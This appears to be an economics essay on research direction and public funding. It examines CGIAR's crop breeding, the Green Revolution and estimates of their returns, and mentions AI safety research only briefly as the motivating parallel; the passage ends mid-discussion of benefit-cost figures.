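# Can Public Research Steer a Technology? Evidence from Crop Breeding and Its Lessons for AI Safety

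## What does it mean for research to have a direction, and why might companies neglect useful work?

The rate of research is how fast a field advances, and its direction is which problems the field works on. Governments offer general tax credits for company research to raise the rate. Governments and foundations also try to change the direction by funding work on particular problems they expect companies to neglect.

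Since 1971 CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, has used public and charitable money to breed crops for poor farmers, while the commercial seed industry, which a few companies now dominate, has bred mainly for farmers who can pay. Companies may also spend too little on AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. It is unclear how much of that shortfall public money can make up.

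### Rate and direction

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) illustrates the distinction with chemistry. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's advances in the early twentieth century led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and to mass production of more powerful explosives. Medicine has a milder contrast. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements, although there is little good evidence that supplements work.

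Farm pests show how the direction of research can favour one place over another. More than half of the world's private agricultural research takes place in North America. In the United States, the corn rootworm does so much damage that seed companies do a great deal of research on controlling it. Moscona and Sastry (2022) point out in *Inappropriate Technology* that the resulting genetically modified maize works less well against the maize stalk borer, an African insect that destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize each year.

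Economists broadly accept public support for research, but many are warier of public influence over its direction, and can point to many governments that tried to pick winning technologies and failed. Acemoglu takes a middle position: competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but some forces predictably pull their choices away from what society needs. One is harm to third parties that prices don't reflect, such as carbon emissions. Another is differences in profit margins, which draw research toward products that sell furthest above cost. Researchers' own tastes matter too. Acemoglu suggests that the prestige of matching human performance has drawn AI research too far toward automation and away from tools that help people work.

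This dispute is mainly about what a government has to know. To correct a distortion, it has to measure the gap between private reward and social value. That is hard, but it doesn't require predicting which technology will succeed, as picking winners does.

### Why a discovery is hard to sell

Much of that gap arises because knowledge is close to what economists call a public good. One person can use a public good without using it up, and nobody can easily exclude others from it. If a farmer learns the best week to sow millet, the neighbours can use that knowledge without leaving the farmer any less of it, and the farmer cannot easily stop them from copying.

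Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why companies have trouble profiting from the information they produce. Information is costly to produce but cheap to pass on, so any buyer can resell it in competition with the original seller. Buyers also face a paradox because they cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Patents, which give an inventor a temporary legal monopoly, solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, a company finds through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. Another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using the discovery, but no workable patent law could collect a payment for every such use.

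An invention's appropriability is the share of its value that its inventor can collect. Arrow concluded that private companies will do too little research because its results are uncertain, its appropriability is limited, and a result costs the same to produce however many people use it. The shortfall should be worst in basic research, whose results mainly serve as inputs to other research. The more successfully a company charges for a discovery, the fewer people use it, even though extra use costs society almost nothing. Arrow therefore saw a need for nonprofit funders, and named agriculture among the fields where governments already filled that role. But he noted that these funders have no market by which to judge how much to spend or whether they have spent it well.

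Arrow's argument concerns the amount of research, but it also applies to direction when appropriability, the share of a result's value that a company can collect, differs between projects. A company that could collect 40% of the value of one result and 5% of the value of another will consider those shares as well as the values when choosing between them. It may pass over a neglected good, a research result that is worth more to society than it costs but that companies underfund because they cannot earn enough from it.

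### Seed that copies itself

Plant breeding is a clear case because its product reproduces. A trait is a heritable property, such as high yield or disease resistance. A breeder crosses two plants with different useful traits, grows the offspring, keeps the best, and repeats the selection over several generations until the plants reliably pass on their traits. The result is a modern variety, as opposed to one that farmers have selected over generations.

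Crops such as wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so the grain a farmer harvests will grow into much the same plant next year. The farmer can save some as seed or sell it to neighbours. In *Encouraging Private Sector Research for Tropical Agriculture*, Kremer and Zwane (2005) identify resale as the main obstacle for a seed company, because once farmers compete to sell a variety, its price falls close to the cost of growing the seed, leaving nothing to pay for the research. Laws against resale are difficult to enforce where many small farmers trade small amounts in village markets. Even in the United States, a 1970 law that restricted the resale of protected varieties but let farmers replant their own seed appears to have done little for wheat research.

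Hybrids give farmers a reason to keep buying seed. Controlled crossing is cheap in maize because the male flowers are in the tassel at the top of the plant and the female flowers are in the ears. Breeders inbreed two parent lines for several generations and then cross them, and the offspring outyield both parents, an effect called hybrid vigour. Farmers can replant the grain, but the next generation yields less. Hamadziripi, Collinson and colleagues write in *Validating a novel genetic technology for hybrid maize seed production* that farmers who want the full benefit should buy new seed every year. Many poor farmers replant anyway. The paper cites surveys that found 13% of farmers doing so in Zambia and, in a 1997 estimate, 40% of households in Malawi.

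That loss of yield protects the company's sales much as a patent would, without the need to go to court. Kremer and Zwane cite estimates that US seed companies kept 30–50% of the economic gains from better hybrid seed between 1975 and 1990, but only 10% of the gains from non-hybrid seed. They warn that this can distort research toward crops and methods that suit yearly sales. The same incentive favours research on farm chemicals and machinery, which do not reproduce.

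### The pull of large markets

A company's return on an innovation depends on appropriability, the share of the value it can collect, and on market size, which determines the total value. The best measurements of how market size affects innovation come from medicine. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population, which enlarges the market for some drugs and shrinks it for others regardless of what drug companies do. A 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to a 4–6% increase in the number of new drugs in it. That count includes generics, but Acemoglu's later review gives about 4% for non-generic drugs alone.

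Public policy can also create a market. Acemoglu reviews work by the economist Amy Finkelstein on US policy decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about two and a half times as likely.

Need attracts much less research when the people in need can't pay. According to Acemoglu, medical research worldwide responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Scarcity can also attract research, as breeders have shifted effort toward crops that heat threatens, probably because smaller harvests raise prices. But this works only if somebody can pay the higher prices.

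### A choice between two projects

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. A seed company has one research team and $60 million. It can develop either an insect-resistance trait for hybrid maize grown in a rich country or a disease-resistance trait for millet, which poor farmers grow from saved seed. For simplicity, both projects are certain to succeed, farmers adopt the seed at once, the benefits last ten years, and there is no interest or cost of producing seed.

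| Invented figures | Maize trait, rich market | Millet trait, farmers save seed | Millet trait, patent fully enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area planted with the trait | 2 million hectares | 5 million hectares | 2.5 million hectares |
| Farmers' gain per hectare per year, before paying for the trait | $20 | $24 | $24 |
| Total gain over ten years | $400 million | $1,200 million | $600 million |
| Company's charge per hectare | $8 every year | $2 once | $2 every year |
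| Company's revenue | $160 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Company's profit after research cost | $100 million | –$50 million | –$10 million |
| Gain to society after research cost | $340 million | $1,140 million | $540 million |

The millet trait is worth three times as much as the maize trait, but the company chooses maize. The last row does not include the company's charge because the charge only moves money from farmers to the company.

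The right-hand column shows a strict patent, which obliges millet farmers to buy seed every year. The company's revenue rises fivefold but still does not cover the research. Charging more does not help. Suppose that at $5 a hectare, farmers have enough cash at planting time to buy seed for only half a million hectares. Revenue then falls to $25 million. The patent has also halved the benefit that the trait would bring if it existed, because farmers on the other half of the land can no longer afford it. With richer farmers or a larger area, revenue could cover the research, so patents may well matter for crops whose growers have some money to spend, but they cannot increase what farmers are able to pay.

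Drug research provides a real test. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement required member countries to grant patents on medicines, with later deadlines for poorer members. Kyle and McGahan (2011), in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, used the staggered dates to test whether clinical trials increased after countries introduced patents. They did for diseases common in rich countries. For diseases concentrated in poor countries, research did not increase when those countries introduced patents. The data run only to 2006, soon after many of the deadlines, and results for medicines may not apply to seeds. Even so, the pattern is what the millet column would lead one to expect.

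Kremer and Zwane observe that governments also have weak reasons to enforce such patents. Once a variety exists, a country's farmers benefit most from cheap seed. A better cassava plant developed for Uganda may be just as useful in Nigeria, so no single country gets the full benefit of encouraging the research.

### Push, pull and crowding

If the buyers cannot pay, someone else must fund the research. Push funding pays for research in advance, as when a donor gives a grant to a CGIAR centre. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay for a result once somebody delivers it or farmers use it.

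In the invented example, push funding would mean a $60 million grant to a public institute, which would then give the millet seed away. Pull funding would mean a promise to pay the company for each hectare planted, while farmers keep saving seed. A payment of $1.20 per hectare per year would cover the research cost, but persuading the company to move its only team from maize would take more than $3.20, or more than $160 million in total. The pull funder would pay more than the push funder if the work succeeds and nothing if it fails, whereas the push funder could lose its $60 million.

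Kremer and Zwane made a similar calculation for a real disease, blast, a fungus that attacks finger millet. The crop is a staple in parts of East Africa and India, but rich countries hardly grow it. Fields yield about 0.75 tonnes per hectare, and blast reduces the harvest by 21% on average. At about $173 a tonne, the loss is roughly $27 per hectare, or about $91 million a year across 3.33 million hectares. They treat that total as the upper limit on what a funder should pay annually for a resistant variety.

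They recommend push funding for basic research, where nobody can describe the desired result in advance and a prize would tempt researchers to keep their findings secret. Pull funding suits a product that a funder can specify, and it spares the funder from judging scientists' promises about their own prospects. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *The Return to Investing in Climate-Resilient Crops* (2023) proposes pull funding that would reward companies for sorghum that tolerates one more degree of heat in West Africa. Payment would follow field trials, regulatory approval and randomised trials on farms, and would depend on how widely farmers planted the seed, which surveys and DNA tests would check. For crops such as groundnuts and potatoes, in regions with few private breeders, it favours push funding.

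Either kind of funding can change how companies spend their own money. Crowding in means that public research increases private research, for instance because companies can build on publicly bred parent plants. Crowding out means that it reduces private research, perhaps because a free variety undercuts a commercial one or a public institute hires the few available specialists. If the institute in the example spent its grant on the maize trait, the company would probably drop its own project and society would gain almost nothing. This judgement depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme.

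### Four links of steering

Steering means changing a field's direction, and a programme has to get four things right to achieve it. Each can fail separately.

Funding has to reach the neglected work to help, and political aims can divert it. Kremer and Zwane describe an American aid programme for tropical farm research that could fund only American universities, partly to strengthen them. A grant also does not automatically change what its recipient does. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Realistic changes of 15–30% shifted the probability of choosing a given research strategy by only one or two percentage points. The survey did not test grants tied to a topic, but it suggests that whom a funder pays matters more than the size or length of the grant.

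Research must lead to results that people can use. Breeders once produced an improved cowpea that shed its leaves and looked promising in controlled conditions, but it did poorly in the mixed plantings that farmers use.

The intended users must then adopt the results. Farmers in Uganda declined an improved sweet potato because the plant was redder than the one they knew. Triticale, a cross of wheat and rye that CGIAR's maize and wheat centre improved for poor countries, spread widely, but overwhelmingly in rich ones. Low adoption can also undo a good choice of project. If farmers planted the invented millet trait on only a quarter of the expected area, its value would fall from $1,200 million to $300 million, below the value of the maize trait the company would have developed anyway.

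Finally, other funders must shift their research in the same direction, or at least not away from it. If the institute's free millet variety led another donor to close its own millet programme, the total effort on millet might hardly change.

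## Did public breeding serve crops and farmers that companies ignored?

By 1950 breeders in rich countries had produced several generations of modern varieties of most of their crops. Few of these helped farmers in the tropics, where soils, climates and pests are different. *Crop Variety Improvement and its Effect on Productivity* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) explains why companies were unlikely to fill the gap. In 1960 no effective law stopped competitors from copying a variety, so a company could expect to profit only from hybrids, which give farmers a reason to buy new seed. Few poor countries had research stations that could do the breeding.

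### From a Mexican wheat project to CGIAR

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, began a wheat-breeding programme in Mexico in 1943, later led by the agronomist Norman Borlaug. In 1960 it joined the Ford Foundation in setting up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. The Mexican programme grew into the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, from its Spanish name). By the end of the 1960s, two more centres, in Nigeria and Colombia, were working on other tropical crops.

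In May 1971 governments, foundations and development agencies formed CGIAR to fund the four centres jointly and add new ones. The World Bank and two United Nations agencies sponsored it, and a committee of scientists advised the donors on which problems to prioritise. ICRISAT, an early addition, opened in India in 1972 to work on the crops of dry tropical regions. Lorek and Curry, in *Past, Present, and Future Histories of CGIAR*, count thirteen centres in 1983, eighteen a decade later and fourteen in 2023. The network cost $349 million in 1998.

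The funders had several motives. Death rates in poor countries had fallen quickly after the Second World War, populations were growing at record speed, and many officials expected food shortages. Lorek and Curry also point to historians who trace the early programmes to the Cold War, when Western planners hoped better harvests would calm rural unrest in Asia and Latin America and keep those regions from turning communist. Such political aims can influence which farmers a programme reaches first, even if they don't harm the science.

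### How a centre's cross becomes a farmer's seed

The centres do not usually deliver seed to farmers. They share the work with national programmes, the public research bodies of individual countries, in roughly this order:

1. A centre collects thousands of farmers' varieties and breeding lines in a gene bank, which is open to other breeders.
2. Its breeders cross plants with complementary traits and select among the offspring for several generations.
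3. It sends seed of the best lines to national programmes in many countries, which grow the lines in trials under their own conditions and share the results.
4. Each national programme may release a line to its farmers as it stands, cross it with a local variety and select again, or reject it.
5. The centre uses the trial results, and reports of new pests and diseases, to choose its next crosses.

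A new variety usually takes ten years or more to develop. It costs a lot to create and little to copy, which suits an arrangement where one centre pays for the collection and the early crosses, and many countries then use them without charge. This arrangement also addresses a problem Kremer and Zwane raised, that no single country gains enough to pay for research its neighbours can use.

### Short rice and Mexican wheat

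Traditional tropical rice and wheat had long stems. When farmers applied fertiliser, the grain heads grew heavy and the plants fell over, so extra fertiliser increased the harvest very little. Breeders wanted a short, stiff stem. For wheat they found one in Norin 10, which descended from short Japanese wheats, and the Mexican programme began crossing short-stemmed plants into its own lines in 1953. For rice they used a short variety called Dee-geo-woo-gen. Within months of starting work, IRRI's breeders crossed it with a tall tropical rice to produce IR8, the best-known rice of the period. The new plants also matured earlier and were less sensitive to day length, so farmers could grow them in more seasons and at more latitudes.

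Farmers in the irrigated parts of Asia and Latin America took up these varieties quickly from the mid-1960s, and journalists called the result a Green Revolution. Much of this speed came from earlier public research, which had given wheat and rice a head start over every other tropical food crop. Wheat breeders could draw on decades of work in temperate countries, and rice breeders could draw on Japanese varieties and a United Nations crossing programme of the 1950s.

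IR8 and its first relatives suited only some of the land. In *Crop Genetic Improvement and Agricultural Development*, Evenson (2000) estimates that the first generation of short rice spread to about 20% of Asia's irrigated rice area. Breeders then added resistance to insects, diseases and other stresses, much of it from farmers' own varieties, and by 1998 modern rice covered more than 90% of that area. Latin American farmers did not adopt IRRI's first varieties, and began growing short rice only after the centre in Colombia had bred it for local conditions.

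### Eight thousand varieties

CGIAR's panel on impact assessment commissioned Evenson and Gollin to measure what the centres had achieved since the 1960s. Scientists at the centres wrote most of the studies of single crops, which could have biased the results in their favour, so the project also included separate studies of productivity in India, China and Brazil. These gave similar estimates of the gains.

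*The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), which summarises the project, covers eleven food crops: rice, wheat, maize, sorghum, millet, barley, beans, lentils, groundnuts, cassava and potatoes. Between 1965 and 1998, more than 400 public breeding programmes in over 100 countries released more than 8,000 modern varieties of these crops. The number released each year doubled between the 1960s and the late 1970s and doubled again by the 1990s. Wheat releases rose from about 41 a year in the late 1960s to 81 in the late 1980s. Rice releases in Asia peaked at about 57 a year in the 1980s, and maize releases had grown fivefold by the 1990s.

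Companies produced fewer than 5% of the varieties, and all of those were hybrids of maize, sorghum or millet. Centre breeders made the crosses behind 36% of all varieties. National breeders made the rest, and 22% of all varieties were national crosses with at least one ancestor from a centre. Yet the centres employed about 3% of the maize researchers and 4% of the wheat researchers working on developing countries' crops.

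Several countries often released the same centre variety under different names, so the 36% counts some varieties more than once. If each variety counts once, the total falls to about 6,000 and the centres' share to 20–25%. However, centre crosses covered about 36% of the land under modern varieties, and land is a better guide to value than the number of releases.

Farmers in developing countries planted modern varieties on 9% of the area of these crops in 1970, 29% in 1980, 46% in 1990 and 63% in 1998. The regions differed widely. The growth columns in the table show Evenson and Gollin's estimates of how much breeding alone added to productivity each year, calculated from the spread of modern varieties and the yield advantage of each.

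| Region | Area in modern varieties, 1970 | Area in modern varieties, 1998 | Yearly growth from breeding, 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13% | 82% | 0.45% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| Latin America | 8% | 52% | 0.32% | 0.61% | 0.79% | 0.76% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4% | 58% | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.51% | 1.06% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1% | 27% | 0.02% | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.55% |

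In every region, breeding contributed more in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1960s, when the Green Revolution became famous. Other changes, including more fertiliser, irrigation and machinery, also raised harvests. Evenson and Gollin credit breeding with somewhat more than half of the growth in farm productivity in developing countries.

### A world without the centres

National programmes would have done some of the work without the centres, so these totals do not measure the centres' own effect. The project's economists therefore simulated a world without the centres, using a model of production and trade in 18 farm products across 37 countries and groups of countries. They ran two versions, in which national programmes made up part of the loss by producing either 50% or 25% more varieties than they really did.

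Evenson and Gollin report these results:

- World food and feed grain prices would have been 18–21% higher.
- Developing countries would have grown 7–8% less food, and rich countries 1–2% more in response to the higher prices.
- Farmers in developing countries would have cultivated another 11–13 million hectares.
- Between 13 and 15 million more children would have been malnourished, most of them in South Asia.

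If developing countries had gained nothing from breeding, prices would have been 35–66% higher. By this estimate, the centres were responsible for less than half of the Green Revolution.

The range looks narrow because the economists varied only a few assumptions. The result depends heavily on how hard they assume India or Brazil would have worked on crop breeding without the centres, which nobody can observe. Evenson's earlier paper put the rise in grain prices at 27–41%, depending on the crop. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, and the same doubt applies to the monetary returns that *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) reviews.

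Lower prices also divide the benefits unevenly. People who buy food gain, and the poorest gain most because food takes the largest part of their income. Farmers also gain if a new variety cuts their costs by more than the price falls. But farmers without a suitable variety have the same costs as before and sell their harvest for less. These farmers lost from the centres' success elsewhere, unless they bought more food than they sold.

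### The argument over wide adaptation

Some critics think the breeding strategy itself left those farmers out. In the late 1950s Borlaug found that some of his Mexican wheats yielded well in places as far apart as Argentina, Kenya and India. Many scientists believed breeders should work in the region where farmers would grow the crop. Borlaug persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to aim instead for wide adaptation, meaning varieties that yield well across many environments. Such varieties made it practical for a few centres to supply the world.

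The Mexican wheats needed plenty of fertiliser and regular water. Marci Baranski's *The Globalization of Wheat* (2022) criticises Borlaug and his allies for treating them as suitable almost everywhere, which gave them a reason to overlook differences in soil, rainfall and wealth (summarised in Madhumita Saha's "Left Behind by the Green Revolution", *Issues in Science and Technology*). Larger farmers on irrigated land gained most, while research on rain-fed and dry land, where most small farmers work, fell behind. In India, the Mexican varieties Kalyan Sona and Sonalika spread across the fertile, mostly irrigated north but not the centre and south.

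Breeders held that a plant selected under good conditions would also do well under poor ones, so breeding for favourable land would help everyone. Baranski counters that the short wheats did well in trials but worse under average farm conditions. The rice record also gives the breeders' view only limited support. The modern rices that Asian countries released were almost all for irrigated land or land with reliable rain. Very few suited unirrigated hillsides, and virtually none suited deep water. Modern rice did spread beyond the first irrigated districts, but only after more breeding for resistance to pests, diseases and local stresses.

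Evenson and Gollin defend the programme on other grounds. They think it unrealistic to expect breeders in poor countries to have produced varieties that needed less fertiliser or water than the best varieties in rich countries. They also object that critics compare the Green Revolution with an ideal instead of with what would have happened without it. According to Mantell (2003), they argue in *Science* that it is unclear what other path would have fed so many more people with less harm to the environment.

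This is a good argument for having the programme, but a weaker one for how it divided its effort. The simulations compare the centres that existed with having no centres, and no one has simulated a network with the same budget that put dry land first. Such a network might have reached more poor farmers, or it might have spent years on harder problems and achieved little. The funders did respond in part, with the Rockefeller Foundation supporting the creation of ICRISAT and India setting up a national research project on dryland farming.

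Saha also thinks that Baranski gives Borlaug too much credit and blame. India had begun to centralise its farm research before Borlaug's wheat arrived, and many Indian scientists had their own reasons to favour wide adaptation. Baranski adds that the emphasis on quick, large harvests also had a Cold War motive, because Western governments saw food production in non-aligned India as a defence against communism.

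### Why Africa came late

African countries released modern varieties in the 1960s and 1970s, but apart from wheat, farmers hardly planted them. According to Evenson and Gollin, this was because international and national programmes tried to save time by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of spending years breeding from plants that already suited African conditions. More suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s.

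Breeders started with few improved plants and little knowledge, which explains the result better than lack of money does. Relative to the value of farm output, sub-Saharan Africa spent at least as much on research and extension as Asia did. But cassava breeders had no improved material to borrow from rich countries, and those working on millet, sorghum and beans had little. International breeding of cassava, sorghum and millet began only in the 1970s, and of rice for West Africa in the 1980s. Across all developing countries, wheat yields more than tripled between 1961 and 2000, while cassava yields rose by 39% and millet yields by 28%.

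Evenson and Gollin compare this delay with the history of hybrid maize in the United States, where Alabama's farmers waited about twenty years longer than Iowa's, until breeders had developed hybrids for Alabama. On that view, Africa would catch up once breeders had developed varieties for local conditions. The next large survey supports this only in part. Walker, Alwang and colleagues (2015), in *Varietal Adoption, Outcomes and Impact*, estimated that in 2010 farmers planted modern varieties on 35% of the area of twenty food crops in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 27% in 1998 for a shorter list of crops.

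| Crop in sub-Saharan Africa, 2010 | Area surveyed (million hectares) | Share in modern varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, West and Central Africa | 10.0 | 66% |
| Maize, East and Southern Africa | 14.7 | 44% |
| Cassava | 11.0 | 40% |
| Rice | 6.8 | 38% |
| Groundnut | 6.4 | 29% |
| Sorghum | 18.0 | 27% |
| Cowpea | 11.5 | 27% |
| Pearl millet | 14.1 | 18% |
| Sweet potato | 1.5 | 7% |

The estimates rely largely on experts' judgement of what farmers were growing, and on a narrow definition of modern varieties. Including selected local varieties that governments had officially released would raise the share for beans from 29% to 50%, and for sweet potato from 7% to about 24%. The maize figures would be lower if they left out maize grown from seed that farmers had replanted for years.

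The crops at the bottom of the table show several ways public breeding can fail. In West Africa, sorghum breeders concentrated on a type called Caudatum, which gave high yields in a short season. But pests, diseases and birds damaged it, and families who ate much of their own harvest did not like it as food, so they kept growing their local Guinea sorghums. Groundnut growers in Senegal and Nigeria still relied mainly on a variety about forty years old. In Niger, harsh growing conditions and unsteady donor support held back cowpeas. Rwanda's potato growers were planting almost only improved varieties before the 1994 genocide destroyed the breeding programme and the seed supply.

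Cassava did better than its history would suggest. Breeders combined high yield with disease resistance, mostly in the sweet types, and donors paid public agencies and charities to multiply and distribute cuttings. Farmers grow cassava from pieces of stem, which are bulky and carry disease, so without that help a good variety can spread very slowly. Pearl millet has one notable success, SOSAT C88, which West African farmers grew on more than a million hectares, more than any other improved variety in the survey.

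*Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties*, a later review of seed policy, describes adoption of modern varieties among small farmers as persistently low and uneven in many places. Researchers have also begun to worry about farmers who adopted a modern variety long ago and have not replaced it, because a variety gradually loses its resistance as pests and diseases change.

### Was there any private research to redirect?

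The evidence is fairly clear that public breeding served crops that companies ignored. Public programmes bred almost all the modern varieties of wheat, rice, cassava, beans and potatoes in developing countries. Even the maize gains in West and Central Africa, the largest for any African crop between 1998 and 2010, involved little private breeding. It is hard to see who else would have done this work, since most countries in sub-Saharan Africa still had no private breeding or research programme in 2019.

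For the same reason, the record provides little evidence on whether public money can turn companies toward neglected work. Most of these markets had no commercial field to steer until CGIAR and the national programmes created one. Hybrid crops, where companies could make money, come closest to a test. By the 1990s companies were releasing more maize varieties in Latin America than public breeders were, and they relied heavily on public breeding material. They entered maize, sorghum and millet after public breeders had made improved parent lines available, and mostly where farmers could afford new seed each year.

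Evenson examined whether governments spent more or less on breeding a crop when the centres supplied varieties of it. In countries that grew little of the crop or had few rural people for their farmland, centre varieties tended to replace national work. In large and densely settled countries they encouraged it, probably because breeders there had more to gain from adapting the new lines. On average, weighted by crop area, the centres raised national breeding effort by about 15%, but effort tended to fall in small countries. Some of these may have saved money sensibly by using centre varieties, while others may have given up the local breeding that the African record shows they needed.

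Public funders can neglect crops too. Yam is the leading crop in sub-Saharan Africa by value of harvest, ahead of cassava and maize, yet Walker and colleagues describe an absence of research on improving it. Their survey still found modern varieties on 30% of yam land, largely because of Côte d'Ivoire, where the share was 75%. A variety introduced there in 1992, known for making a good porridge, had spread quickly. Public funders put rice and wheat first because breeders already knew how to improve them, hungry countries ate a great deal of them, and governments wanted results soon. Public programmes don't need to make a profit, but they still have to choose among problems, and the crops with the least earlier research look least promising.

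## How large were the gains, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Evenson and Gollin's simulations of a world without the centres depend on guesses about what national programmes would have done instead. Economists have also measured the gains by comparing crops that received modern varieties early with crops that received them late, and by pooling hundreds of estimates that compare the benefits of research with its cost. Both methods give large figures, but both still depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

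### Early crops and late crops

Countries that planted many modern varieties may also have had better roads, schools or governments, so a simple comparison between countries could overstate the gains from breeding. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) addresses this by using the year in which an international centre first released a variety of each crop. The first releases came in 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, and 1982–84 for millet, sorghum and cassava. Individual countries had little influence on this order, which depended mostly on how much breeders in rich countries already knew about each crop.

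The study first compares crops within each country. A good monsoon or the arrival of tractors tends to help every crop, so if wheat yields rise faster than millet yields after 1965, new wheat varieties are the most likely reason. The data cover 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010, and include 16 crops with release dates for new varieties and nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that nobody bred intensively. Before the new varieties were released, a crop's yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after the release, they were 9% higher relative to the other crops, and after forty years they were 75% higher. The rise is slow because farmers adopt new varieties gradually and breeders keep improving them.

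Gollin and colleagues then turn these crop effects into a figure for each country, using the mix of crops it grew in 1961–64. Suppose a country got half the value of its food crops from rice and half from taro. Cereals with modern varieties gained about 1.3% a year, so by 2010, 44 years after the first release, rice yields would be about 77% higher than otherwise. Taro gained nothing, so the country's average gain would be about 39%. Using separate estimates for each crop and each country's actual mix, they find that modern varieties raised food crop yields by 44% in the average country between 1965 and 2010.

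That figure holds land and labour fixed, and the full effect was probably larger because farmers also moved land and labour into the improved crops. But the comparison removes only changes that affected all of a country's crops. If farmers gave extra fertiliser or water mainly to the new wheat and rice, the estimate for the varieties also includes the gains from those inputs.

### What a ten-year delay would have cost

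To estimate the effect on income, Gollin and colleagues test whether countries that depended more on farming, and on crops with early releases, grew faster afterwards. They did, starting about ten years after 1965. Before then, the data show no clear difference in growth between countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize and the rest. The researchers then use the estimates to calculate how developing countries would have fared by 2010 if the Green Revolution had come later or not at all.

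| Difference from what happened, 2010 | Ten-year delay | 25-year delay | No Green Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields | –15% | –33% | –49% |
| Income per person | –17% | –36% | –51% |
| Population | +4% | +10% | +18% |

A ten-year delay would have cost $1,273 per person in 2010, or $392 in today's least developed countries. The loss over the whole period adds up to about $83 trillion, roughly one year of the world's income. Gollin and colleagues call the last column somewhat implausible, because companies or national programmes would probably have made similar varieties eventually. They think a delay of at least a decade is a reasonable guess, but say that nobody can know. The 17% is therefore the loss from an assumed delay, and it measures the centres' contribution only if that assumption is about right.

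The effect on income is surprisingly large for a change in farming. Alston and colleagues estimate that farm productivity growth from all sources in developing countries since 1961 was worth about $1.3 trillion in 2016. The ten-year delay would have cost about $5 trillion in 2010 alone. If both figures are right, most of the loss must fall outside farming. Gollin and colleagues offer two explanations. Higher yields let workers leave farms for better-paid work, and families had fewer children, so each worker supported fewer people. Smaller families account for about a fifth of the income effect.

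Alston and colleagues criticised a 2019 draft, which put the contribution of modern varieties at $14 trillion in 2010. They suspected that it overstated how strongly yields affect income, and that it credited the varieties with gains partly due to fertiliser, irrigation and farmers' skill. They also thought it credited the international centres with gains that were due to national programmes. The published version has a different design but still finds a loss of about $17 trillion in 2010 if the Green Revolution had never happened, so the objections still matter. The comparison between countries is also open to doubt because many of the rice growers were in Asia, and some of them, such as South Korea, industrialised quickly for reasons that had little to do with rice. The rice growers and the other countries grew at similar rates before 1965, which makes the comparison more credible but does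 not show that they would have continued to do so without the new varieties.

The researchers' working paper, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2018), also called *Two Blades of Grass*, used each country's soil and climate, instead of the crops it already grew, to judge how well the new crops suited it. It found that planting modern varieties on another 10% of a country's cropland raised income per person by about 15%. Both versions point to large gains, but their agreement is only modest extra evidence because the same team produced both, using much the same history of releases.

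### Pooling two hundred estimates

Alston and colleagues worked from individual projects. They searched for every study that had estimated the return on CGIAR research and found 115, many with several estimates each. For comparison, they gathered studies of developing countries' own public research programmes.

Their measure is the benefit-cost ratio, the present value of a programme's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. Present value gives less weight to later benefits and costs. At the 5% yearly rate they use, a dollar of benefit twenty years from now counts as about 38 cents today. A ratio above 1 means that a programme was worth its cost.

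Most of the original studies reported an internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which a project would just break even. Readers tend to treat it like the interest on a savings account, which leads to absurd results. If the $4 billion that the United States spent on public farm research in 2005 had earned 50% a year, compounded for 35 years, it would have grown by 2040 to more than ten times the projected output of the whole world. Alston and colleagues therefore converted the rates into ratios wherever they could. They also kept only studies of research that had already had its effects.

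| | CGIAR research | National programmes in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (studies) | 203 (78) | 577 (144) |
| Median ratio | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Average ratio | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| Ratio after adjusting for differences between studies | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio | 9.0–15.8 | 8.6–11.4 |

The median estimate is much lower than the average because a few estimates are very large. The estimates for CGIAR range from 0.6 to 230. Alston and colleagues settle on a round figure of 10, with a plausible range of 5 to 15.

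Crops account for 188 of the 203 CGIAR estimates. Only five estimates concern the management of soil, water and other natural resources, and their median is 2.9. CGIAR has also worked on forests, fish and policy, and Alston and colleagues guess that only about half its spending since 1971 went to agricultural research. So 10 is a fair summary of the crop breeding that researchers chose to study, but a less certain guide to the whole budget.

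### Nine projects against the whole budget

Evaluators like to study successes. If a centre runs ten projects and an economist measures the best one, the resulting ratio describes only that project. Alston and colleagues had a second reason to suspect a bias towards successes in evaluations of CGIAR, which depends on donors renewing their support each year. Per dollar spent, economists have evaluated it about nine times as often as developing countries' national programmes. Reviews of its record also tend to come in clusters, perhaps when its funding is under threat.

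They answer by taking nine large studies that reported total benefits in dollars and comparing those benefits with the cost of everything CGIAR did, including work that failed or that nobody evaluated. The benefits had a present value of $1,783 billion, and CGIAR's costs from 1960 to 2010 came to $59.7 billion.

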